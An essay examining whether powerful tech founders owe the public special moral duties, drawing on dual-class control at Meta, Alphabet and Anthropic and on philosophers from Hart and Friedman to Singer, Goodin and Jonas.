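# Do powerful tech founders owe the public a special moral responsibility, and how does concentrated control over AI change it?

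## How founders keep control, and what responsibility means

Founder control is a founder's power to decide company matters without being outvoted by other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg has it at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin have it at Alphabet (Google's parent company), and the seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have had it jointly since November 2026. These companies' decisions affect many people who never chose the founders. They affect people who use the products, people whose work or schooling changes because others use them, and, in the case of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), possibly everyone. "The public" here means everyone a company's decisions affect, whether or not they are customers. Philosophers, lawyers and politicians disagree about whether these founders owe the public anything beyond what all people owe each other.

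In debates about founders' responsibility, people tend to misjudge how much a given founder can decide and to use "responsibility" to mean several different things within one argument.

### How a minority owner wins every vote

A share normally gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote. One vote per share is the default rule in Delaware, the state whose law governs most large American companies. Under that rule, a founder must own more than half of the voting stock to be sure of winning every shareholder vote, and founders who raise a lot of outside money rarely own that much. But Delaware lets a company write a different rule into its charter. The usual one is dual-class stock, where the public buys shares with one vote each and the founders keep shares with, say, ten votes each. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of all the shares and each of hers has ten votes, she has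 10*s* votes against 1 − *s* for everybody else, so she wins whenever *s* is larger than 1/11, or a little over 9%.

Dual-class stock, which lets founders keep more votes than other shareholders, used to be less common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, it was 15 out of 31. Ritter also compared the three-year returns of technology companies that had listed since 1980 with those of similar stocks. The dual-class companies beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points, while the single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. These returns don't show that founder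 control causes good performance, since founders whom investors are desperate to back can ask for more votes, but they help explain why people keep buying shares that can't outvote the founders. Those investors know the terms when they buy, whereas people who are only affected by the company's decisions never agreed to them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its founders control in a less common way. Its Class A shares, with one vote each, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company also issued a single Class F share, which carries no right to profits but has 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. That share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei (Anthropic's chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (its president and board chair), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The 50.1% is a fixed proportion,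 as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains from the final prospectus, so the company can issue new stock to raise money without diluting it. Class A holders share the remaining 49.9%, and Anthropic warns them in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" on which stockholders vote.

Inside Founder LLC each of the seven has one vote, and a majority directs the Class F share. On ordinary matters, then, any four of them are enough, as Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, pointed out on the day of the public filing. (Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder too, is not a member and has no say in it.)

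According to prospectus figures in Financial Express, each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering and kept between 237 and 241 million, which is 3.2% of Class A and 1.6% of the total vote. Four founders together hold just under 13% of that class. These percentages probably predate a late enlargement of the offering. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Anthropic sold 956.4 million new shares, up from the 801.4 million it had marketed. Recalculating with the larger number lowers the Class A percentages only slightly, to about 3.1% for each founder and 12.5% for the four.

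The founders own even less than 12.5% of the company, because that figure excludes Class N shares, which generally do not vote. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold a large block of them. At the offering price of $83, four founders' shares were worth about $79 billion and the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on shares outstanding, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Those four founders therefore owned roughly 7% of the company.

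Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority of four votes. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, so the outside shareholders decide. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) describes this default as one its writer would not have thought of. The founders' 50.1% is enough to win almost any shareholder vote, but it fills only three of the seven board seats, because a separate trust elects the other four directors.

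The arrangement is designed to last, though. A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" for removal, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which draws on an early copy of the filing. The threshold for selling too many is evidently high, since on Lichtenberg's account a founder can give away 98% of their stock and keep a say. Four founders who did that would decide the vote with about a quarter of one percent of Class A between them. The arrangement has no expiry date, and the process of ending Class F starts only when fewer than three eligible founders have remained for 90 consecutive days. The company takes the share back, without payment, after a further 450 days. According to The Legal 500, the first confidential draft of the prospectus contained no founder share, and Anthropic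 added it in a later amendment. This bears on responsibility because it shows that founder control was chosen on the way to the stock market rather than left over from the company's founding.

Nasdaq calls a company in this position a "controlled company", meaning that one person, group or firm holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. Controlled companies are exempt from some of the exchange's rules about independent directors. Financial Express reports that Anthropic expects to use the exemption only for the committee that nominates directors, and has kept its audit and pay committees fully independent.

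### The other founders

Dario Amodei on his own cannot carry a shareholder vote; he needs three colleagues. Zuckerberg needs nobody. He controls about 61% of Meta's votes, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. (By coincidence the seven Anthropic founders arrive at almost the same figure, 50.1% plus seven times 1.6%, if they all cast their personal shares the same way as the Class F share. The difference is that seven people have to agree.)

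In October 2026 Meta's board approved a plan to give every shareholder one new non-voting Class C share for each share already held. About half the value of Zuckerberg's holding would then be in non-voting shares, which he could sell without losing any of his 61% of the votes. Shareholders filed ten lawsuits, and Meta has agreed not to issue the new shares while the case goes on. The trial is due to start on 19 April 2027, according to CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit*. Meta says it needs the flexibility to pay for acquisitions, talent and AI infrastructure. The dispute is over how much stock Zuckerberg must own to keep the control he already has.

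Page and Brin hold Class B shares in Alphabet, which carry ten votes each. According to the company's recent proxy statements, these shares give the two of them together a little over half of the vote, though neither has a majority alone. Elon Musk's position at SpaceX, which now contains his AI company xAI, is closer to Zuckerberg's. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's 2026 listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread it among seven people.

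Sam Altman has no founder control by the definition above. OpenAI has not listed its shares and does not plan to before 2027, a nonprofit foundation appoints its board, and Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in the company. Yet when the board dismissed him in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. His influence was strong enough to reverse the board's decision, even though the board had the formal authority. Such influence is more fragile than a charter provision because it depends on other people's continued willingness to follow.

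### Power over what?

Shareholder votes give power over who sits on the company's board, whether the company merges, and what its charter permits. Most of the public has no direct stake in these decisions. It does have a stake in two other kinds of power, which a founder who controls the company may or may not also have.

One is power over users and dependents. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes how a small group writes the rules on safety, access and acceptable use for Claude's users, who would have no more say in those rules if they bought shares. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual ability in cybersecurity, and chose not to build image and video generators. Both may well be good decisions, but they limit what other people can do. The founders who vote the Class F share also hold the posts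 from which such decisions come, including chief executive, president, chief compute officer and chief science officer. The Class F share does not itself set any rules for Claude, so voting power and power over users overlap at Anthropic mostly because the same people hold both.

Zuckerberg controls 61% of the vote at Meta, so shareholders cannot pass a resolution he opposes. For years the company resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject. The settlement does not prove that the activists' proposals would have protected any child, but Zuckerberg's control removed the normal means by which outsiders might have forced the company to address the issue.

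The other is power over public policy. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, recounts how Delaware rewrote part of its company law in 2025 after Musk and Zuckerberg had threatened to move their companies' legal homes elsewhere. Renta says the new law makes it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny when they deal with their own company. The timing does not prove that the threats caused the change, and Renta opposes the change. Still, Delaware relies partly on incorporation fees, so it has reason to listen to someone who can carry out a threat to leave. Moving a company's legal home takes a shareholder vote, which makes the threat less credible from a chief executive whom shareholders could overrule.

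A person can have one of these powers without the others. Altman has a good deal of the second and third kinds but almost no votes, while the founder of a dual-class firm that makes accounting software may have complete power over the company and almost none over anyone else. An argument that power creates a special responsibility therefore has to specify which power. Zuckerberg's control of 61% of the votes describes his position relative to Meta's other shareholders, and it takes a further argument to show that he has power over a teenager who uses Instagram.

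### The captain and the ship

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart uses a story about a sea captain to illustrate four ordinary senses of the word "responsible". The captain is responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He drinks throughout the voyage and is responsible for the loss of the ship, though he claims that storms were responsible. Doctors find him responsible for his actions, and courts then hold him responsible for the deaths.

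Role responsibility is the captain's charge over his passengers: a set of duties that comes with a post, and that he had before anything went wrong. Causal responsibility is only a matter of what brought the result about, which is why a storm can have it. Liability responsibility means that a person is properly answerable for a harm, by way of punishment, compensation or blame. It usually follows causing the harm but need not, since an employer can owe damages for an accident that a driver caused. Capacity responsibility is the ordinary adult ability to understand what one is doing and to control it. (This is not capacity in the sense of having the means to help, which is a different idea and a much more contested ground for duties.)

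Founders clearly have capacity in Hart's sense. Whether they caused a particular outcome is a question of evidence, which is often difficult to assess. The philosophical trouble starts with role. Directors and chief executives hold offices with legal duties, which run mainly to the company and its shareholders, but "founder" is not an office and only describes someone who was there at the beginning. Nobody appointed the founder to look after the public, and the public did not put itself in the founder's care as passengers do with a ship's captain. Anyone who claims that a founder has a captain's kind of responsibility to the public therefore has to explain where it comes from.

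Hart's senses of responsibility also differ in time. Blame is for what someone did, while a duty concerns what someone must now do, and a person can have either without the other. If a storm brings down my neighbour's tree across the road, he is not to blame, but it may well be his job to clear it. A founder who sold out ten years ago may deserve blame for a design decision that she no longer has any power to undo. Past wrongdoing is one possible ground for a future duty, but public arguments about technology founders often go from evidence of past harm to a conclusion about future conduct without explaining why the first supports the second.

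Founders' legal duties are a poor guide to their moral ones, because they could have a moral duty that no court will enforce, or a legal duty with little moral weight. The lawsuits over Meta's Class C shares accuse Zuckerberg and the board of breaching duties to investors. If the plaintiffs win every point, they will have established that he owed something to a Californian teachers' pension fund, but not whether he owes anything to the billions of people who use his products. Anthropic's directors have a wider legal duty than Meta's because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. But it would be odd if founders' moral duties depended on the legal form they chose for their company.

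Most of the argument depends on the distinction between general and special duties. Everyone has general duties, such as not to injure, deceive or steal. A special responsibility is a duty that only some people have, because of what they did, received, promised or hold. (Hart drew a parallel distinction for rights in 1955, between those that people hold against everyone and those that arise from particular dealings or relationships.) A rough test is whether the founder would still have the duty without the position. A chief executive who lies about a product's safety does wrong on an enormous scale, but breaches the same duty as a market trader who lies about a kettle. Much criticism of technology founders is of this kind. It may be just, but it doesn't need a theory of special responsibility. The theory is needed only for demands that nobody would make of the trader: to give up control,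 to hold back a lawful and profitable product, to spend money on repairing harms that others did, or to answer to people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

A founder's duty differs from the company's. Meta pays its own settlements, and Zuckerberg bears the cost in proportion to his shareholding, which is far smaller than his 61% of the votes. A company can owe compensation or a safer product, while a founder, as a founder, can owe a particular use of personal power: to vote a certain way, appoint or dismiss people, speak up, or give up the special shares. The duty changes again when a group shares control. Olah or Clark, with one vote in seven, cannot reasonably be expected to change Anthropic's course by voting alone, though each could have a duty to try to persuade three others to vote the same way.

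A claim of special responsibility therefore has four parts: who has the duty, to whom they owe it, what it requires them to do, and why they have it. "AI founders have a responsibility to humanity" includes the first two but leaves out what the founders must do and why.

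## The case that founders owe the public nothing special

Sceptics about special responsibility accept that founders have the same general duties as everyone else, but deny that starting or controlling a successful company adds to them. On their view, a founder who gives her money away or takes up a cause does something good, but she would do no wrong by spending her time and money on leisure instead.

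The best-known defence of something close to this view is *A Friedman doctrine*, a magazine essay by the economist Milton Friedman (1970). Adolf Berle had argued the shareholders' side and E. Merrick Dodd society's side in the *Harvard Law Review* in the early 1930s, as Zingales recounts in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*. Friedman's essay gives two arguments that people often treat as one. This section separates them because founder control weakens one and strengthens the other.

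### Whose money is it?

The agency argument is about whom an executive works for:

1. A corporate executive is an employee of the company's owners.
2. An employee's job is to run the business as the owners wish, within the law and ordinary ethical custom.
3. Owners generally wish to make as much money as possible.
4. An executive who gives up profit for a social aim therefore spends the owners' money on something they did not ask for.
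5. So an executive, as an executive, has no responsibility to pursue social aims.

Premise 2 leaves more room for morality than Friedman's reputation suggests. He rules out deception and fraud. He lets executives follow whatever duties they recognise as private people, using their own time and money, and they may even refuse to work for a particular company. He also allows that owners may want something other than profit, as the people who set up a hospital do.

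Suppose a founder's ten-vote shares make up 10% of the company, just enough to win every shareholder vote. Friedman's executive answers to the owners because they choose him and can dismiss him. Nobody can dismiss this founder, so she is her own employer for most practical purposes, and premise 1 is true of her only formally.

A founder who controls a company but owns only 10% of it still has to consider the other shareholders. If the company spends $1 billion on a social aim, $900 million of that belongs to people who couldn't have stopped her. But they knew she had control when they bought their shares, and if the prospectus also told them that the company might put a public purpose ahead of profit, they have little to complain about. Anthropic's investors bought into a public benefit corporation, which is at least partly like Friedman's example of a hospital, a corporation set up to provide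 a service rather than make a profit.

A deeper limit of the agency argument is that it applies less the closer a founder comes to being an owner in sole charge. In his one short paragraph on owners who run their own firms, Friedman writes that a proprietor who gives up profit for a social aim is spending his own money and has every right to do so. Friedman is claiming that a proprietor may do this, and he offers no argument about whether a proprietor ought to. Similarly, an accountant hired to look after a widow's savings shouldn't send them to a famine appeal, but this leaves open whether the widow should.

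### Taxes without an election

Friedman's other argument is political:

1. An executive who spends on a social aim in a way that shareholders, customers or workers would not have chosen makes them pay for it, through lower returns, higher prices or lower wages.
2. Making people pay for a general social purpose, and deciding how to spend the proceeds, is what governments do when they tax and spend.
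3. Nobody should have that power unless a political process selects and controls them.
4. No political process selects or controls corporate executives.
5. So executives should not use their companies for social aims.

He also raises practical doubts. Someone who is good at running a company may know nothing about fighting inflation. If an executive tried anyway, the shareholders would probably fire him, and the customers and workers would probably leave for less scrupulous competitors.

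Shareholders can't overrule a founder who has voting control, and customers have little power over her if her company has few rivals. Friedman worried little about proprietors, partly because he thought they rarely had monopoly power, so any costs they passed on to others would be small. That reason doesn't apply to a founder who controls a trillion-dollar company, because she has a proprietor's freedom but runs a far larger business.

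The taxation argument therefore counts most heavily against founders who appoint themselves guardians of the public. Good intentions are no defence, because premise 3 concerns who selects and controls the decision-maker. The argument applies to Anthropic's founders when the company keeps a powerful cybersecurity model from most customers, and it would apply to Zuckerberg if he changed what billions of people see because he thought it would be good for them. It also applies to some critics of founders. Friedman complained that the shareholders then campaigning to make General Motors more socially responsible wanted other shareholders to pay, against their will, for causes the campaigners had picked. He would presumably have said the same about the investors who raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings.

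One weakness in this argument is that declining to sell something usually isn't much like a tax. If a shop doesn't stock cigarettes, smokers can walk to the next one. The refusal works like a ban only when there is no other shop, so how far a founder "governs" by withholding a product depends on what else people can get.

The other is more damaging, I think it is fair to say, to Friedman's conclusion than to his premises.

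Friedman treats the profitable course as the neutral one. In his essay, an executive who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interest requires is spending the shareholders' money. But when a factory's smoke ruins the neighbours' washing, the neighbours bear a loss for the sake of the shareholders' returns, and they never voted for that. If the factory installs a filter, the shareholders bear the expense instead. Where the law doesn't settle the matter, either decision places a burden on somebody, and premise 3 counts equally against both.

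Friedman answers that people who want cleaner air should persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and pass a law. That is a good answer when legislatures can act and companies don't interfere, but a worse one when a founder can put pressure on the legislature, as Musk and Zuckerberg did when they threatened to move their companies out of Delaware. So for a founder with this much power, the taxation argument supports requiring that she not make such decisions alone, rather than letting her do whatever is most profitable. This raises the question of whether private power over the public can be legitimate at all.

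### A quarter in the box

Friedman's arguments are about company money. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the classic reply to a simpler and common view, that anyone who has made billions must owe something back. Nozick imagines a society with whatever distribution of wealth the reader thinks is fair. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each home ticket, which fans drop into a box with his name on it. A million people come during the season, so he earns $250,000 and ends up with far more than anyone else.

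Everyone had a right to the money they started with, and everyone who paid chose to pay. The people who stayed at home still have what they had before. Nozick concludes that the new distribution is just, because whatever arises from a just starting point by just steps is itself just. His target was the idea that wealth should follow some pattern, such as equality, but the argument extends easily to founders. The customers got what they paid for, so the account is settled and there is nothing to give back. (Whether founders owe anything for publicly funded research and the like is a separate question, about fair play.)

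The Chamberlain argument works against the claim that a fortune by itself creates a debt, but it works less well for power. The fans who gave Chamberlain their quarters did not also give him control of the league. The philosopher G.A. Cohen made a version of this point in 1977, arguing that one reason to limit what a person may hold, however he came by it, is to stop him getting too much power over other people.

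People who never bought a founder's product matter too. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is worse off, but Nozick could reply that she never had a right to keep her customers. He could not say the same about a woman whose face somebody has put into a forged sex video, because she has lost something she did have a right to.

Nozick also accepted a limit on ownership, adapted from John Locke: owning a thing must not leave others worse off than if nobody had owned it. A man who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. A researcher who invents a cure from ordinary materials may, because without him the patients would have had no cure. Founders naturally think of themselves as the researcher, and when they launch a product they are usually right. Ten years later, when hospitals and schools have rebuilt their work around the product and the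 old ways of doing the job have gone, cutting people off may leave them worse off than if it had never existed, so the founder's position looks more like that of the man who owns the water hole.

### Two dollars in every hundred

Some defenders of founders go further and argue that the public has already gained more from founders' innovations than the founders have. They cite a 2004 working paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations, where surplus is the value to society minus the cost of production.

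Nordhaus based his estimate on productivity, prices and profits across the economy, not on the earnings of individual inventors. When an innovation makes something cheaper to produce, the producer keeps whatever part of the saving isn't passed on to buyers through lower prices. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain. The 2.2% figure combines that share with Nordhaus's judgment that their extra profit shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors copy them, while society continues to benefit.

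A simplified version of the sum, which ignores growth, shows how the two numbers combine. If *r* is the yearly rate at which future money loses value, a permanent gain of 1 a year is worth 1/*r* today, and the innovator's shrinking slice is worth 0.07/(*r* + 0.20). The innovator's share of the whole is therefore

0.07 × *r* / (*r* + 0.20),

which comes to about 2.2% when *r* is 9%.

Commentators soon used the figure in moral arguments. *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, described society as paying innovators $2.20 for every $100 of welfare they create, and asked why they work so cheaply. One possible answer, which the post takes from Nordhaus, is that they are too optimistic. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), arguing that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", because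 creators of technology keep only about 2% of its value.

But philanthropy means giving away what one could have kept, and Nordhaus estimated what innovators were *able* to keep. A baker isn't donating to her customers when they would have paid more for the loaf. And a person who has done a great deal of good can still owe something to those she has harmed. A surgeon who leaves a swab in a patient must answer for it, even after a thousand successful operations.

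The estimate also leaves out much of what matters in judging a particular founder:

- **Harms.** Productivity statistics do not subtract a teenager's lost sleep or a town's dirty air. (They also miss much of the benefit of free products such as web search, which helps the founders' side.)
- **Monopoly.** The 2.2% is an average for an economy in which imitators usually caught up. In the formula above, a company that began with half the gain and lost only 5% of its extra profit a year would keep about 32%.
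- **Who gains.** The other 98% is a total. It can be large even if some people lose their livelihoods, provided that others gain more.

Nordhaus was studying the stock-market boom of the late 1990s. He calculated that new-economy companies would have had to capture about 90% of the surplus they created to account for a rise in value of about $6 trillion. That is far above the 2.2% innovators had kept in the past. If Anthropic's $1.1 trillion value at its offering price were 2.2% of the surplus from its innovations, that surplus would total $50 trillion. Share prices reflect other things too, but investors may expect the company to keep much more of the surplus than innovators used to.

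Fortune (2023) read Andreessen's manifesto as a political tract mainly concerned with bashing opponents, while the newsletter post *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* defended him against a Gizmodo writer who had called the manifesto an apology for unrestrained capitalism. Neither response settles whether he has shown that founders owe nothing special, and parts of his own text suggest that he doesn't quite believe it. He lists "social responsibility" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against technology, but he also names monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture as enemies, and warns that there is no limit to how crazy things can get without market discipline. His case for leaving founders alone depends on that discipline. He also writes that deaths which a suppressed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". If so, anyone who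 can hold back a life-saving system has a very heavy duty, especially the founders of AI companies.

Andreessen discussed the manifesto with his business partner Ben Horowitz in October 2023. Their firm reposted the recording, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on 1 January 2026 without adding any new argument.

### What profit-seeking is for

The most useful reply to these arguments comes from Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who likes markets. He set out what he calls the market failures approach in *Business Ethics Without Stakeholders* (2006) and restated it in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023). He asks why people let businesspeople charge as much as they can and try to take each other's customers, when it would be wrong to treat friends that way.

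Heath answers that competition turns this behaviour to everyone's advantage. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market becomes Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The conditions include many sellers, buyers who know what they are getting, and prices that cover all costs, including those that fall on outsiders. A company can then raise its profits only by serving people better or more cheaply. If the conditions fail, it can also profit by hiding defects, imposing costs on its neighbours or shutting out rivals, and the reason for tolerating the pursuit of profit no longer applies. He concludes that exploiting such failures is wrong even when it is legal.

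Brennan, in a favourable review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, compares these norms to good sportsmanship: a player may try hard to win without exploiting what the referee misses. Pouryousefi (2023), in a review of *Ethics for Capitalists*, describes Heath's position as a middle course between "anything goes" and the ethics of the pulpit. Heath exempts businesspeople from some everyday duties, but only as far as competition requires. His rules in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* include not creating barriers to entry and not opposing regulation that would correct a market's imperfections. Friedman had required "open and free competition without deception or fraud", and Heath in effect works out what that requirement involves.

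Suppose two founders sell hospitals the same program for deciding which emergency patients a doctor sees first. Ana has fifty rivals. A hospital that dislikes her price or her error rate can switch within a month, and a regulator can test the program and order her to withdraw it. Beth has no rivals left. Every hospital keeps its records in her format, switching would take years, and no regulator has the staff or the access to examine her program.

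Like any seller, Ana must not lie about her error rate or lobby against safety tests. Otherwise she can charge what the market will bear and refuse to add features she finds boring, because someone else will supply them. Beth can't reason the same way, because hospitals will pay her higher prices whether or not her program has improved, and no rival will expose a flaw she keeps quiet about. On Heath's approach, she has to publish her errors, let hospitals take their records elsewhere, and help regulators who want to inspect her program, even though no law requires it.

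The rule against exploiting market failures binds Ana as well as Beth, so a sceptic could say that Beth has no *special* duty. But what the rule requires of Beth depends on her position, and she would lose most of these burdens if forty-nine competitors entered the market. Whether or not we call her duty special, saying that she owes what every seller owes no longer describes what she has to do.

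Heath's approach has its own problems. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue argue that even a perfectly competitive market can permit serious harms, because an efficient outcome may still be terrible for somebody. They add that in real markets the approach requires too much of companies if the aim is efficiency, and too little if the aim is something less. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, doubts that it applies to real markets. Part of the difficulty is the theory of second best, which holds that when one condition for efficiency fails, meeting the others does not necessarily bring the market closer to efficiency. If Ana publishes her errors while all her rivals hide theirs, hospitals may switch to worse programs. Beth has less of an excuse, because her customers have no alternative.

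Another objection concerns founders with political influence. Heath counts seeking favours from the state as one more way of exploiting a market failure. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that when such favours do harm, the government has failed rather than the market. The distinction matters in practice because even fifty competitors would not stop a legislature from giving a founder whatever she asks for. Heath's rules are also narrower than some critics would like. Because they concern how to make money, Beth could follow every one of them and still keep control of her company for life.

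The sceptics' case still supports a presumption that a founder owes the public only what everybody owes, and her wealth and fame aren't enough to overturn it. The presumption is reasonable when people can refuse her product or switch to another, when the law can address the harm she does and she doesn't write that law, and when the burdens of her decisions fall mostly on people who agreed to bear them. The maker of a calendar app easily meets all three conditions. When a founder fails to meet one, as Beth does, the presumption no longer holds, but working out what she owes still requires a ground for the duty.

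## Whether the power to help or harm creates a duty

The most familiar ground proposed for such a duty is power itself. The idea is at least as old as Luke's gospel, in which Jesus warns that those who have received much will have to give much. Stan Lee and Steve Ditko's first Spider-Man story gave it its modern wording in 1962. *Noblesse oblige*, which dictionaries trace to the Duke of Lévis's maxims of 1808, expresses a related idea but ties the duty to rank, so a duke who can do little owes as much as one who can do a lot.

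Applied to a founder, the argument goes like this:

1. A serious harm threatens some people.
2. The founder is able to prevent it.
3. She can do so at a cost that it is reasonable to ask her to bear.
4. Nobody else is as well placed to prevent it.
5. So she ought to prevent it.

Power here means the ability to prevent a particular harm. Mark Zuckerberg can have Instagram's designers change what a fifteen-year-old sees, but he is no better able to fight malaria than anyone else with the same money. The claim that this power creates a duty also needs a moral principle that connects being able to help with having to help. Philosophers have proposed several, and they disagree about what power contributes to the duty.

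### Where the duty comes from

Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* while at least nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. This is the best-known principle linking the power to help to a duty. A weaker version, which he thought was enough for his purposes, covers only very bad things that we can prevent without sacrificing anything morally significant. In his example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death.

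Singer's principle does not require premise 4. He denies that distance matters or that a bystander's duty shrinks because other people are also doing nothing. Retellings tend to add the premise back. The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026), a review of David Edmonds's book about the pond, specifies that there is no one else around. On Singer's view, a founder has the same duty as a schoolteacher but can give far more before the sacrifice becomes significant.

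In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin looks for what is common to duties that most people already accept, such as those to family, friends and clients. He concludes that we have special responsibilities to protect people to the extent that their interests depend on our choices. People are always vulnerable to someone in particular and in some particular respect. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog essay on the book, gives the example of an airline passenger who stops breathing. The duty to resuscitate him falls mainly on a nurse or a trained flight attendant, and a philosopher who never learned how has an excuse.

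Goodin's principle fits founders better than Singer's because it explains why the duty belongs to one person rather than another. Hospitals depend on Beth, the founder whose emergency-room program has no rivals left, in a way they don't depend on other rich people. But the principle is less helpful for deciding whether they should depend on her in the first place.

In *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001), David Miller asks who should put a bad situation right when several people could. The capacity principle gives the job to whoever is best able to do it. Miller thought this principle conflates how effective a person would be with how much the job would burden them. In a passage quoted in Ballivian's *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), he points out that the strongest swimmer on the beach may also be the most frightened, so we have to weigh effectiveness against burden before we can say whose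 capacity is greatest. Ballivian disagrees, arguing that a man in work clothes can save a child just as well as a woman in a swimsuit, even though the rescue will ruin his clothes. Ballivian seems right about what "capacity" means, but the burden on the rescuer still has to count somewhere, so it has a separate premise in the argument above.

Besides capacity, Miller's grounds for responsibility include having caused the harm, being to blame for it, and belonging to the same community as the victims. Dzah, in a thesis on Miller's 2007 book, adds having benefited and "outcome responsibility", which is roughly responsibility for the results of one's own choices even without fault. Miller doesn't think any one ground always outweighs the others. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, also treats capacity as one of many sources of duties. So a founder may be the best person to deal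 with an emergency, while someone else who caused it ought to pay for it afterwards.

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) is about harms that no single person can prevent. Her main example is sweatshop labour, which thousands of firms and millions of shoppers sustain, mostly without breaking any rules. Young argues that everyone who takes part shares a responsibility to join with others and change the system. What each should do depends on their power over the process, their privilege (how much they gain from it), their interest in changing it, and their collective ability (whether they belong to an organised group that can act). In her theory, taking part creates the responsibility, and power only helps determine how much each should do. A founder usually has a lot of power, privilege and collective ability, but may have very little interest in change.

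Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979) that older ethics could concentrate on neighbours and contemporaries because human action didn't reach much further. Technology now lets people alter the conditions of life for those not yet born, so he thought responsibility had to reach as far as the power does. His models are the parent and the statesman, who are each responsible for every aspect of other people's good, including in a future they won't control. Parents have this responsibility because a newborn needs them, whether or not they agreed to it, while a statesman chooses to seek it.

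Founders seek their position, as Jonas's statesman does, but a statesman usually has some claim to act for a community, and the public are not a founder's children. Jonas gives a good reason for the makers of far-reaching technology to think further ahead than other people. He also wanted them to give forecasts of catastrophe more weight than forecasts of benefit, which is harder to accept when holding a technology back could also lead to deaths. He doesn't explain what would entitle a private person to take charge of everyone else's future.

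### Does irresponsible power disappear?

Keith Davis, an American management scholar, brought the link between power and responsibility into business ethics in the 1960s. Garriga and Melé's *Corporate Social Responsibility Theories* (2004) describes his two principles. The "social power equation" is the moral claim that businessmen's social responsibilities arise from the amount of social power they have. The "iron law of responsibility" is the prediction that "whoever does not use his social power responsibly will lose it." Davis expected other groups to eventually take over the neglected responsibilities. Teaching notes from the University of Pittsburgh call the prediction *The Law of Long-Run Self-Interest, or the Iron Law of Responsibility*, and self-interest is the better description. Taken alone, the prediction gives a founder a reason to seem responsible enough that others leave her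 in charge.

Founder control makes the prediction less likely to come true, at least inside the company. Meta's other shareholders can't remove Zuckerberg, however badly they think he uses his power. Courts and legislatures still have some power over him, but Meta's settlement over children's safety did not reduce his voting power. The law is also hard to refute because Davis's fuller statement of it includes the words "in the long run". A founder who has kept control for forty years could still lose it later.

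The moral claim doesn't depend on the prediction. If anything, it matters more when the prediction fails, because the public then depends more on the founder's own conduct for protection. The claim's weakness is that it makes responsibility proportional to power but doesn't specify what the responsible person has to do. Davis himself was equally firm in rejecting the views that business is responsible for everything and that it is responsible for nothing.

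### One swimmer, ten swimmers and a boat

Suppose a strong swimmer is the only person near a child who is struggling in a pond. All four premises hold, so she has a duty to go in.

A sceptic can agree that a passer-by should rescue a child in danger and still deny that she has a special responsibility. Everyone has a duty to rescue people when it requires little sacrifice, and she happens to be there. The sceptic is right about where her duty comes from, but a duty that anyone in her place would have can still be hers alone if nobody else is there. If she walks on, the child's parents have a complaint against her that they don't have against the rest of the town.

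The sceptic's point does matter for how long the duty lasts. A passer-by must rescue someone drowning in a pond, but she doesn't have to keep watch over the pond afterwards, and if an injury later stops her swimming, she no longer has to attempt such rescues. A founder whose duty came only from her ability to help could likewise end it by selling her shares.

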